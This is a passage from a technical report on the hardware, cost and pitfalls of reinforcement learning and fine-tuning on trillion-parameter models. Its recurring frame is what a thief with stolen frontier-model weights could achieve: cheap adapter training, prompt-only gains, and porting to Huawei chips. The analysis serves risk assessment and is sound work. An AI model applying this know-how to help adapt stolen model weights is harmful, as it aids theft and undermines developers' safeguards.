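Full-parameter training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. That is the 12 bytes that the QLoRA researchers counted for the weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages, plus 4 for a more precise copy of the weight. The trainer needs the precise copy because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. For Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model with 1.04 trillion weights, the total is

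1.04 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 16.6 TB.

Activations come on top of this. They are the intermediate results for each token, which the trainer keeps until it has computed the gradients.

A frozen model needs no gradients, running averages or precise copy, and 4 bits per weight are enough to run it:

1.04 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 0.52 TB.

Real files are slightly larger because some parts of the model stay in 16 bits. For example, a 4-bit version of the later Kimi K2.6 takes about 590 GB, according to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*.

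Jiang (2026), in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, estimates that full-parameter reinforcement learning on Kimi K2 Thinking needs at least 288 A100s with 80 GB each. Training uses 256 of them, with 20.5 TB of memory in total, of which about 3.9 TB is left for activations and everything else. The other 32 hold a second, 16-bit copy of the model that generates the rollouts. The estimate assumes that sequences are only 4,000 tokens long and that nothing is offloaded to CPU memory.

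At the $1.18 per A100-hour that DeepScaleR's developers paid, 288 GPUs would cost about $8,200 a day. A modest team could afford a few days of that, but would probably have more trouble finding 288 GPUs with fast connections between them and getting the software to work.

Adapters greatly reduce the memory, but on an MoE model they are not tiny. Jiang gives the size of a rank-32 adapter for Kimi K2 as 32 billion numbers, about 3% of the model and as many as in the whole Qwen model behind s1. Part of the reason is the shape of the experts' matrices, which are smaller than the 7,168 by 7,168 matrix in the earlier example. For a 7,168 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has

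16 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 147,456 numbers,

or 1.0% of the original, compared with 0.45% for the square one. At 16 bytes each, 32 billion trainable numbers take 0.51 TB, about as much as the whole frozen model in 4 bits. The two together still need only a sixteenth of the memory for full-parameter training.

### Mind Lab's adapters for Kimi K2 and GLM

Mind Lab is a Chinese company that started in October 2025 and has just over 30 employees. Cheng's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* reports that in December 2025 the company used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for Kimi K2 on 64 H800 GPUs. Together, those GPUs have 5.1 TB of memory, just enough for two 16-bit copies of the model (4.2 TB) and a rank-32 adapter.

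Cheng also reports that the run came close to full-parameter results with about 10% of the usual GPU resources. But the run's 64 GPUs are 22% of Jiang's minimum of 288, and both types of GPU have 80 GB of memory. The 10% must therefore refer to a larger conventional set-up or a different measure, such as GPU-hours. Cheng gives no scores to support the comparison with full-parameter training.

*MinT* (2026), Mind Lab's paper on its training system, reports that the training task was Countdown, the number puzzle from TinyZero. A 3-billion-weight model can learn Countdown for under $30, so the run is evidence that the system works on a trillion-weight model, but not that the training gave Kimi K2 a useful new skill.

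In a later run with a more practical purpose, Mind Lab trained an adapter for GLM-5.1, a large finished model from Z.ai, to answer with working parts of a user interface as well as text. Each of the 40 training steps used 32 requests with eight attempts at each, for 10,240 attempts in all. The average reward rose from about 0.21 to 0.27, and only 5 of the 256 responses in the last step failed outright. The gain is modest and on the company's own measure, but Z.ai had probably not trained the model much on this task.

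In July 2026 Mind Lab released Macaron-V1, which adds four adapters to the frozen 744-billion-weight GLM-5.2, one each for chat, agent work, coding and interfaces. The software chooses one adapter for each request. The company labels each adapter as 1 billion weights, but *Macaron-V1* (2026) acknowledges that the released files hold about 7.7 billion numbers each. Together the four add up to about 4% of the model.

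Mind Lab reports that Macaron-V1 outperforms GLM-5.2 and had the best score in six of 12 tests. Some of those tests are Mind Lab's own, and *Macaron-V1* describes the results on its personal-assistant tests as in-distribution, meaning that the tests resemble what the model was trained on. The company has not compared the four adapters with a single adapter trained on the same budget. Even so, a firm of about 30 people built a commercial product on a very large model without changing any of its original weights.

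### Orbit: one machine with eight GPUs

SphereLab's *Orbit*, free software from a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reduces the hardware to a single machine with eight B200s, which have about 1.4 TB of memory in total. Orbit keeps the model frozen at 4 or 8 bits per weight and trains a 16-bit adapter, either LoRA or a related type called OFT, which rotates the original weights instead of adding to them.

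Two 4-bit copies of Kimi K2.6, one for rollouts and one for training, would take about 1.2 TB and barely fit. Two copies of the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro would need 1.6 TB, so the rollout and training software would have to share a copy or take turns.

The adapter has to stay separate from the compressed weights because most changes from reinforcement learning are too small to move a 4-bit weight from one permitted value to the next. Merging the adapter into the weights and compressing them again would erase much of the training. Instead, the adapter stays in 16 bits, as in QLoRA, and the software adds the adapter's output to that of the compressed layer.

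SphereLab tested Orbit on three large models. *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, by xyzlabs, summarises the results. Kimi K2.6 improved in reward, test accuracy and pass@k over about 200 steps, and the smaller DeepSeek V4-Flash improved on the same measures over more than 100 steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro trained without trouble but did not improve meaningfully, because it was already strong on the training problems. A thief who stole a good finished model could easily see the same lack of improvement.

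Training can also take far more memory than the model's size implies. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes training an adapter on GLM-5.2 with two machines of eight B200s each, one for training and one for rollouts. At 4 bits per weight, the model should take 372 GB. Once the training library had loaded it, the weights took about 110 GB on each of eight GPUs, or 880 GB in total, and the job ran out of memory. Patronus AI then halved the memory the weights used.

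The team then ran into two more faults. The GPUs in the training machine held different experts, but the software gave all of them the same block of the starting adapter and showed no error message. Then the reward collapsed during training, and none of the standard remedies helped. The cause was a regularisation term, a part of the training objective that normally limits how much the model changes, and training worked once the team removed it.

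### Training every weight, and why rollouts cost so much

Prime Intellect used far more hardware to train GLM-5 on software engineering tasks. Its set-up had 28 machines with eight H200s each, or 224 GPUs. It spreads the weights, gradients and optimiser data over many GPUs, and it can handle texts of up to 131,000 tokens. A step with 256 rollouts took less than five minutes, which is at most

224 × 5/60 ≈ 18.7 GPU-hours.

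At $2 per GPU-hour, a step costs about $37 and 200 steps about $7,500. An average rollout takes 0.073 GPU-hours, compared with about 0.09 in DeepSWE's 2025 run, which trained a model less than a twentieth of the size. The comparison is loose because the rollouts differed in length and the H200 is a better chip than the H100, but the software has clearly improved. Prime Intellect was measuring speed and published no scores from before and after the training.

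Full-parameter training is possible on even larger models. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, trains all 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's newest model. They keep only the 16-bit weights on the GPUs permanently and put the precise copy and Adam's running averages in the computers' ordinary memory. They also store the averages in 16 bits. This takes 2 bytes per weight on the GPUs and 8 in ordinary memory:

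2.8 trillion × 10 bytes = 28 TB.

That matches the size they give for one saved copy of the training state. Saving it to a shared disk system the usual way would take 75 to 90 minutes, so they wrote a faster method.

Activations, the intermediate results of the model's calculations, also took up a lot of memory. With about 100,000 tokens on each GPU, a simple implementation of one function in Kimi K3 stored more than 100 GB of them. A custom version stores only the function's input and recalculates the rest when needed, which saves about 90 GB per GPU. Together with updating the weights in small pieces, this reduced the number of GPUs needed for each copy of the training system by about 40%.

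As a test, Applied Compute trained a coding agent for 50 steps in under a day. The agent matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion weights had taken several days to reach. Applied Compute sells this kind of training and did not give the number of GPUs, so the claim is hard to assess. Such training also does not require Nvidia's GPUs, since *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports full-parameter training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei chips.

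In all these runs, rollouts usually take more GPU time than updates, even though training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. A trainer can process every token of a finished text at once, but a model writing an answer must produce its tokens one after another, and the GPUs must read the active weights from memory again for each one. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* reports about 113 tokens per second for a single Kimi K3 conversation without special shortcuts. At that speed, a 64,000-token rollout takes more than nine minutes.

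Running many attempts together makes much better use of the hardware, but the attempts take different lengths of time. Prime Intellect notes that long coding tasks can last a few hours, partly because the model keeps stopping to run programs and read the results. With new weights every five minutes, a two-hour attempt spans 24 updates. Like Cursor, Prime Intellect updates the model during an attempt, and it discards the attempt if its oldest parts are too out of date.

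Each tool result also adds text that the model must process before it can continue. In some of Prime Intellect's environments, the model processes four input tokens for every one it generates. The company therefore uses separate GPUs for processing input and generating output, so that one long file does not delay all the other attempts.

LoRA does little to reduce this cost. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full-parameter training, because the trainer can skip gradients for the frozen weights. Nearly three quarters of the GPUs in INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning produced rollouts. If the same split applied, cutting the remaining quarter by a third would lower the total by only about 8%. LoRA is useful on large models mainly because it needs fewer GPUs at one time and the trainer sends only the adapter to the rollout machines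 after each update. Full-parameter training must send changes to the whole model at every step, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains.

Compressing the model helps more with rollouts. Feng and Bertoncini can run a 4-bit Kimi K3 on one or two machines with eight B300s each, while a 16-bit version needs four. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes training that prepares models of about a terabyte for 4-bit rollouts, which then fit on one machine and avoid slow connections between machines.

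### Kimi K3's rise from 43.3% to 76.7%

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Each MoE layer has 896 experts, 16 of which are active for each token. LMSYS used software called Miles to train a rank-32 adapter for the model on 64 GB300s. In 12 hours, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13 of 30 problems (43.3%) to 23 (76.7%), and it was still rising when the run ended.

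The 33-point gain is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points even if the two tests had been independent. The more important question is why such a strong model started at 43.3%. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Its smaller predecessor, Kimi K2.5, scored 93.3% on the 2026 AIME.

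The low starting score almost certainly comes from the test's limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. LMSYS notes that a correct solution counts as wrong if it runs past the limit. At launch, Kimi K3 always reasoned at its maximum setting, and a hard AIME problem can take many times 4,096 tokens. VibeThinker-3B had 64,000 tokens per attempt during training, and even DeepScaleR started with 8,000.

The run used the same limit in training, so the model had a strong reason to learn to finish sooner. It also had little opportunity to learn anything else. Each of the 60 steps used 64 attempts, which makes

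60 × 64 = 3,840 attempts.

Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt provides at most one bit of information, so the scores supplied fewer than 4,000 bits. That may be enough to teach a model to be brief, but it is too little to teach much mathematics. The training therefore mostly recovered ability that the short limit had hidden, and the final 76.7% is probably still below what the original model would score with a normal limit. LMSYS reports only the scores under the short limit, so the size of any real gain in mathematics is unknown.

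Shorter reasoning is still useful because it reduces the compute needed for each answer. But someone who wants Kimi K3 to solve more AIME problems can let it write more. The result shows that an adapter can quickly change the behavior of a 2.8-trillion-weight model, not that the model's ability improved by 33 points.

The run took

64 × 12 = 768 GPU-hours.

LMSYS gives no price. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the rental would cost $3,840, and it would stay below $10,000 at any hourly price up to $13. The cost is low for such a large model partly because the run made few attempts. Each attempt took 0.2 GPU-hours, nearly three times as much as in Prime Intellect's set-up, although none could be longer than 4,096 tokens. At that rate, a run with as many attempts as DeepSWE's, about 102,000, would need more than 20,000 GPU-hours, and longer answers would require even more.

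Memory was also tight. Each of the 64 GB300 GPUs had 277 GiB available, but the rollout software used up to 225 GiB and the trainer about 155 GiB, so the two had to take turns. The rollout software ran a 4-bit copy of the model, while the trainer used a 16-bit one. The table below compares the runs by the total memory of their GPUs.

| Model | Weights | What was trained | GPUs | GPU memory | Reported result |
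|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (estimated minimum) | 1.04 trillion | Every weight | 288 A100 | 23.0 TB | – |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | Adapter | 64 H800 | 5.1 TB | Trained on Countdown puzzles |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | Adapter | 8 B200 | 1.4 TB | Better scores after 200 steps |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | Adapter | 16 B200 | 2.9 TB | Stable after several repairs |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | Every weight | 224 H200 | 31.6 TB | Steps of under five minutes |
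| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Adapter | 64 GB300 | 19.0 TB | AIME 43.3 → 76.7, short answers only |

### When the two programs choose different experts

Most of these systems use one program to produce rollouts and another to train on them. For each token, the trainer works with the ratio

ρ = p(trainer) / p(rollout),

where the two values are the probabilities that the programs give the token. If the weights have not changed since the rollout, ρ should be exactly 1. In practice the programs round their arithmetic differently, so it is slightly off.

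The errors usually stay small in a dense model, but in an MoE model a tiny error can send a token to a different expert, as it could in the training of Composer 2. In Jiang's example, the rollout program scores expert 7 at 0.501 and expert 9 at 0.499, so it uses expert 7. The training program scores them at 0.498 and 0.502, so it uses expert 9. The token then goes through different weights, which may change its probability a lot.

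Suppose the rollout program gave the token a probability of 0.60 and the trainer computes 0.45. The ratio is 0.75, which is outside GRPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO would treat the token as if training had already lowered its probability by a quarter, even though no training has taken place. Enough of these errors can make training unstable.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) attributes instability in MoE reinforcement learning mainly to routing differences. Its remedy, rollout routing replay, makes the trainer reuse the recorded choice of experts, much as Cursor did for Composer 2. Nvidia's free training library now includes the method, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes.

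Measurements of replay's benefit vary. Prime Intellect found that it cut the mismatch between the two programs about tenfold. *Relax* (2026) reports a reduction of only about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the reward rose equally well with and without replay. On the same model, *MinT* reports that about one token in 10,000 fell outside its recorded route without replay and one in 77,000 with it, although the two runs differed in length. A small MoE model can evidently train well without replay, at least for a while. The case for replay is stronger in long runs on large models, where a collapse wastes much more money.

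Replay also creates a lot of data. A model like Kimi K2.5, which uses eight experts in each of 60 layers, makes 480 choices per token. For 256 rollouts of 131,000 tokens, at 2 bytes per choice, the record takes up

480 × 131,000 × 256 × 2 bytes ≈ 32 GB

at every step. Prime Intellect had to rewrite part of its software to handle such records. In the tests for *Relax*, replay made each step 32% slower in one widely used training system and 1.9% slower in the researchers' own.

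Recording the experts does not remove every mismatch. GLM-5 also selects which earlier tokens to attend to, and small errors can change that selection in the same way. Mind Lab cannot replay these selections, so it ignores any token whose ratio ρ is too far from 1.

Compression is another possible cause of the mismatch, but Feng and Bertoncini found about the same mismatch in Kimi K3 with 4-bit rollouts as with 16-bit ones. They suggest this is because only 47% of the weights that Kimi K3 uses for a token are in low precision. For GLM-5.2 the figure is about 97%, so the result may not hold for that model.

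Plain bugs can produce the same symptoms. Jiang describes a case where the rollout program numbered all the model's layers while the trainer counted only the MoE layers, so the trainer used completely wrong experts. Feng and Bertoncini found another bug while working with Kimi K3. The rollout program calculated the product of two sets of weights once at startup and kept using it after reinforcement learning had changed those weights, which silently corrupted their rollouts.

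None of these faults stops a run with an error message. LMSYS looks for them by having both programs score the same fixed text after every update. If the adapter reaches the rollout program correctly, the two scores move together. A thief could use the same check, but it reveals only that something is wrong. Finding the cause takes people who know both programs and the model's architecture. For Kimi K3's new architecture, LMSYS had help from the model's developer.

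### Adapters compared with full-parameter training

The evidence that adapters work for reinforcement learning is fairly good. LoRA matched full-parameter training in the Thinking Machines runs on Llama and in the company's larger experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, which used harder mathematics problems. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and trained a rank-32 adapter on the original model to imitate them, using 100 problems. The adapter reproduced the trained models' accuracy on two mathematics tests while changing less than 0.5% of the parameters. This shows that a small adapter can hold what reinforcement learning adds, but not that it would have learned the same thing without a trained model to imitate.

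Other results show a small disadvantage for adapters. In the *SRPO* experiments on Qwen3-32B, full-parameter training scored 82.0 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.7 for a rank-128 adapter and 78.3 for a rank-64 adapter. Full-parameter training needed 256 GB of memory, while the adapters needed 68 to 78 GB. The gap in scores is about one problem on the exam, which most people with limited hardware would accept.

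The settings matter more with LoRA. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full-parameter training, and that very large batches hurt LoRA more. Adapters placed only on the attention layers, which let tokens draw on earlier text, did worse than adapters on the other large layers, even with the same number of trainable weights. In an MoE model, those other layers are the experts, which is why a good adapter for Kimi K2 is so large.

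Raising the rank can lower accuracy. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128. They hypothesize that this happened because LoRA concentrates its changes in a few directions. Unsuitable settings may instead explain the drop, because Kazakov and Javat trained all their models under one protocol, while Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate at each rank. A trainer can try several settings cheaply on a small model, but each failed attempt on a trillion-weight model occupies at least a whole machine of eight GPUs.

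Adapters have a more mixed record in supervised fine-tuning. Baseten (2025) tested them on writing clinical notes and found that those of rank 8 and above matched full-parameter training with up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a more careful comparison, with 10 to 20 seeds per method, in which LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

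The gap is much larger when a model has to learn a long procedure. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on example customer service conversations. On insurance claims, the most complex procedure, a grading model scored task success at 2.10 for a rank-128 adapter and 4.47 for full-parameter training. The dataset had only 2,700 conversations, less than a tenth of Baseten's largest, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. In *TimeWarp* (2026), which tested agents that use websites, adapters of every rank also did significantly worse than full-parameter training, partly because the agents trained with adapters tended to stop early with a wrong result.

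Adapters fall short most clearly in continued pretraining. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites an experiment on Llama-2-7B in which rank-256 adapters matched full-parameter training in instruction tuning but not in continued pretraining. A thief who wanted to repeat Cursor's first stage, with a large body of new code, would therefore probably need full-parameter training and the hundreds of GPUs it requires.

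Reinforcement learning on a narrow task is much more accessible. Jiang argues that a small change to a very strong model can be worth more than full training of a weaker one. That is a good reason for someone who already has the stronger model's weights to start with an adapter. However, the direct comparisons by Thinking Machines and in *SRPO* used models with at most 32 billion weights, so it is still uncertain how closely an adapter matches full-parameter training on a trillion-weight model.

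## SLAI T-Rex: DeepSeek-V4 specialised for operations research

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research organisation, trained every weight of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on Huawei chips. This avoided the limits of adapters. In July 2026 the institute described the work in *SLAI T-Rex*, which focused on operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as staff rosters, delivery routes and factory schedules.

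The project is especially relevant to stolen weights because DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated its own SFT examples, which a thief without a stronger teacher model would also need the stolen model to do.

### A staffing problem turned into equations

One test question describes a shop that pays senior citizens $500 a week and young adults $750. The shop needs at least 50 workers, at least 10 of them young adults, and at least one young adult for every three seniors. Its weekly wage bill must stay below $30,000, and the task is to find the lowest possible bill.

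With x seniors and y young adults, the problem is to minimise 500x + 750y subject to

x + y ≥ 50, y ≥ 10, 3y ≥ x and 500x + 750y ≤ 30,000,

where x and y are whole numbers. A program called a solver, such as the commercial product Gurobi, then finds the best values. Here they are 37 seniors and 13 young adults:

500 × 37 + 750 × 13 = $28,250.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash got all four constraints right but allowed x and y to be fractions, so the solver's answer was to hire 37.5 seniors and 12.5 young adults for $28,125. That answer is correct for the formulation the solver received, but the solver can't detect that the formulation is wrong because it doesn't have the original question. It can be used to check a model's work only if someone already has the right answer for comparison.

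### How solvers filtered the training data

To get reference answers for continued pretraining, the team used a program to generate the equations for planning problems and solved them with Gurobi. The team discarded problems with no solution or a trivial one, such as a plan in which nothing happens. A language model then turned the equations for each remaining problem into a business story that did not reveal the answer. A model that saw only the story had to write the equations and code again. The document entered the training data only if the new code gave the original answer.

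Wrong equations can produce the right number by coincidence, so the team also checked that each problem's essential parts were present. *SLAI T-Rex* gives the example of a company that must choose which sites to open. The cheapest valid plan costs 590. A program that omits the fixed cost of opening a site gives 315, and one that omits the sites' capacities gives 565. All three programs run without error, and the solver labels each result optimal.

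The team added research papers, Gurobi's examples and public problem collections, bringing the pool to about 100,000 documents. Operations research made up roughly three quarters of the training mixture, and the rest was mathematics, code and general English.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated the SFT data by creating new problems from existing ones and writing solutions with Gurobi code. The model's average over four tests was 60.5% before training, 62.4% after training on 3,000 examples, 64.2% after 10,000 and 62.9% after 50,000. The team suspects the score fell with 50,000 examples because repeated rounds of generation amplified the model's own mistakes.

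Cleaning the 10,000 examples worked better than adding more. One language model repaired each example and added a short checklist about variable types, the objective and the constraints. A second model reviewed the repair without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a program then ran the code. In one transport problem, the reviewer caught that the first model had changed a delivery cost from 2 to 3 in the written description but not in the code. The reviewer rejected 826 examples and the final checks removed another 293, which left 8,881. SFT on these raised the average to 66.4%.

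### What each training stage added

Of the four tests, NL4OPT consists of short word problems like the staffing question, and OptiBench has a wider range, including nonlinear problems. Those two and B4O-Feasible check the program's numerical answer against a reference. B4O-ORGEval is stricter because it compares the structure of the equations, including which variables appear in which constraints.

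| Test | Untrained Flash | After SFT | After continued pretraining and SFT | GPT-5.4-Mini | Untrained, five examples in prompt | Fully trained, five examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 84.08 | 86.93 | 89.52 | 87.89 | 88.24 | 90.66 |
| OptiBench | 63.33 | 64.17 | 67.12 | 66.17 | 66.00 | 66.89 |
| B4O-Feasible | 60.47 | 65.93 | 71.22 | 73.84 | 78.20 | 74.78 |
| B4O-ORGEval | 34.26 | 48.73 | 59.39 | 43.40 | 71.57 | 84.52 |
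| Average | 60.54 | 66.44 | 71.81 | 67.83 | 76.00 | 79.21 |

The full pipeline raised the average by 11.27 points. SFT alone contributed 5.9 points, and continued pretraining before SFT added another 5.4. The comparison with and without continued pretraining is fair because both versions used the same SFT examples and settings.

The last two columns make the result much less impressive. When the prompt contained five worked examples, the untrained model averaged 76.0%, higher than the fully trained model's average without examples. The untrained model's score on B4O-ORGEval more than doubled. The examples did not change the weights, so the model must already have been able to write most of these equations. A planning problem can often be written correctly in several ways, but B4O-ORGEval accepts only the structure of the reference solution, and the examples showed the model which style to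 use.

When both models' prompts included examples, training added only 3.2 points. All of that gain came from B4O-ORGEval, and the trained model scored lower than the untrained one on B4O-Feasible. A better prompt costs almost nothing, so anyone planning to specialise a stolen model has reason to try one first.

The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 70.2% to 77.3% on pass@4, which is not comparable with the single-attempt scores in the table. SFT alone had already reached 76.7%, so continued pretraining can have added little. The smaller Flash model improved from 70.1% to 78.9% on the same measure. Since the small model does as well as the large one, this test is probably a poor measure of what strong models can do.

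### The lead over GPT-5.4-Mini

The specialised Flash model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini by 3.98 points, and B4O-ORGEval again accounts for the whole lead. Both models average 76.0% on the other three tests. GPT-5.4-Mini also had no training in the style that B4O-ORGEval rewards and no examples in its prompt. Five examples might well have put it ahead, given how much they helped the untrained Flash model.

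GPT-5.4-Mini was also a small model built to be cheap, so beating it is weak evidence of an advantage over OpenAI's best models. One of the four tests, OptiBench, may have leaked into training, because it appears in the team's list of collected training material. Any leak probably had little effect, because continued pretraining added only 3 points on that test.

In November, the same team made a harder comparison in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), using 131 problems that it prepared with experts' help and kept out of the training data. The team started with a newer version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, skipped continued pretraining, and used SFT on 1,410 examples followed by reinforcement learning. The model's score rose from 38.3% to 50.9%, compared with 45.0% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 44.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

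The small specialised model matches much stronger general ones, which is a more meaningful result than its win over GPT-5.4-Mini. It is uncertain whether it is better than GPT-6.1-Sol, because its lead is less than eight problems. The choice of the 131 problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 4 points, and the lead shrinks to 1.5 points on the 93 hardest problems.

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement this time. On the hard problems, SFT lowered the score from 26.9% to 18.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.9%. Reinforcement learning without SFT reached 33.9%, although the two runs followed different schedules.

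The team also found a way to learn from problems that the model always fails, using little extra compute. A program that ran but gave the wrong answer earned 0, while one with a syntax error earned −0.15. Suppose four of eight attempts run but give wrong answers, and the other four have syntax errors. The average reward is −0.075, so the programs that run have an advantage of 0.075 and the others −0.075. The model at least learns to write programs that run. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the trained model scored 25.5% on the hard problems, slightly worse than without training.

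Tools helped more than training. The untrained model scored 40.9% on the hard problems when it could run its code, read the results and try again. It reached 49.5% with six added sets of instructions and automatic checks for operations research. Each attempt could take up to 30 steps and two hours, so every answer takes more computing. The team has not tested its trained model with these tools, and the gains from tools and training may overlap.

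### Full-parameter training on Huawei chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The team measured its efficiency by model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical computing speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 11.67% with publicly available training software. The team raised this to 34.22%, 2.93 times the baseline, so the same run would take about a third of the time. The baseline also ran on Huawei chips, so the improvement doesn't show how they compare with Nvidia's.

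Each processor has only 64 GB of memory, so the team had to spread the model over many of them, and moving data between them initially took up 52% of the measured running time. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 separate calculations, most lasting less than 20 millionths of a second. The team divided the model differently, merged many small calculations into larger ones, and moved the optimiser's data to ordinary memory. It also built an AI agent that rewrote some of the slowest code.

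The team trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash by SFT on 128 processors in eight machines. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* explains that each 910C chip contains two processors, so the team probably used 64 chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Shenzhen government said the team used at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

The June announcement of the larger run, as told in 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), describes a month of work and more than 1,500 training steps at 27 seconds each. That many steps take

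1,500 × 27 / 3,600 ≈ 11 hours.

Most of the month therefore probably went into getting the system to work. Later problems were just as hard to find. In one reinforcement learning run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reward collapsed around step 130 because the rollout and training software handled two small calculations differently. After the team corrected both, a 150-step run remained stable.

Tom's Hardware points out that post-training a model on Huawei's chips does not show that they can pretrain a frontier model, which is a much larger job. DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run for an earlier model on Ascend chips in 2025, even with Huawei's engineers on site. But this weakness matters little to a thief, because the stolen model is already pretrained.

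The help the team received matters more. Huawei took part in the project, and *SLAI T-Rex* lists 65 contributors. DeepSeek had also designed V4-Pro with Huawei's Ascend chips in mind. An American company is unlikely to have done the same, so anyone who stole its model would first have to rewrite the model's specialised code for those chips.

That work may be getting easier. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core software libraries, and Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature. A large Chinese institute with Huawei's support can already train every weight of a 1.6-trillion-weight model without Nvidia hardware, but a small group without that support would find it much harder.

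### Medicine, where no solver can check the answer

Operations research is unusually convenient for post-training because a solver can automatically test a complete answer. Medicine has exam questions with answer keys, but a model can pick the right option for the wrong reason, and its score is weak evidence of whether it would give a real patient good advice.

In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied an approach like s1's to medical questions. They fine-tuned models on worked examples of medical reasoning, and those with fewer than 10 billion weights set new records for their size. But reasoning for more than about 4,000 tokens tended not to help. Forcing the model to recheck its work, which had raised s1's mathematics score, sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. They concluded that the main obstacle was missing medical knowledge, which longer reasoning cannot supply.

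Those scores come from the model's developers, and an independent study of earlier medical models had less favourable results. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they started from, using the best prompt for each model. With three examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and tied in the rest.

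The pattern resembles the SLAI T-Rex results, in which a few examples in the prompt removed most of the apparent benefit of training. But the operations research team could use a solver to find faulty examples before training on them, whereas a team working on medical advice would need doctors.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, found that even after further training, the model remained less capable in dangerous domains than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk.

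## What further fine-tuning damages in a finished model

Supervised fine-tuning made DeepSeek-V4-Flash worse at hard planning problems, even though the Shenzhen team had prepared the examples to teach that skill. New training can also damage skills unrelated to the new task, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting can do more harm to a finished model than to a base model, because it can undo the developer's post-training.

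### Why new training erases old skills

A language model uses many of the same weights to write code, follow instructions and answer questions about chemistry. Fine-tuning moves those weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new examples, and that loss doesn't measure how well the model keeps its old skills.

A toy model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. An old skill works as long as a + b = 2, and a new task needs a = 3. The new task's loss doesn't depend on b, so training moves a to 3 and leaves b at 1. The sum becomes 4 and the old skill breaks, even though a = 3 and b = −1 would have worked for both tasks.

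SFT pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model gives the next token of an example a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is almost ten times as strong at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the forgetting in SFT to "confident conflicts", where the model assigns a high probability to one continuation but the example contains another. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, which seldom contain tokens to which it assigns a very low probability.

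### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this difference protects old skills. For each of three tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use), they trained many copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small finished chat model, with different settings. They trained some by SFT and others by GRPO with a reward only for success. They tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a set of programming problems.

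The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept their old scores almost unchanged as they learned the new task, while SFT copies that learned it equally well lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss elsewhere.

The group then looked for a measurement that would predict the loss. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts:

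D = Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y) / p(y)).

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y, and p(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to the same answer. D is 0 if training has changed nothing, and it grows large when the trained model almost never gives answers that the original often gave.

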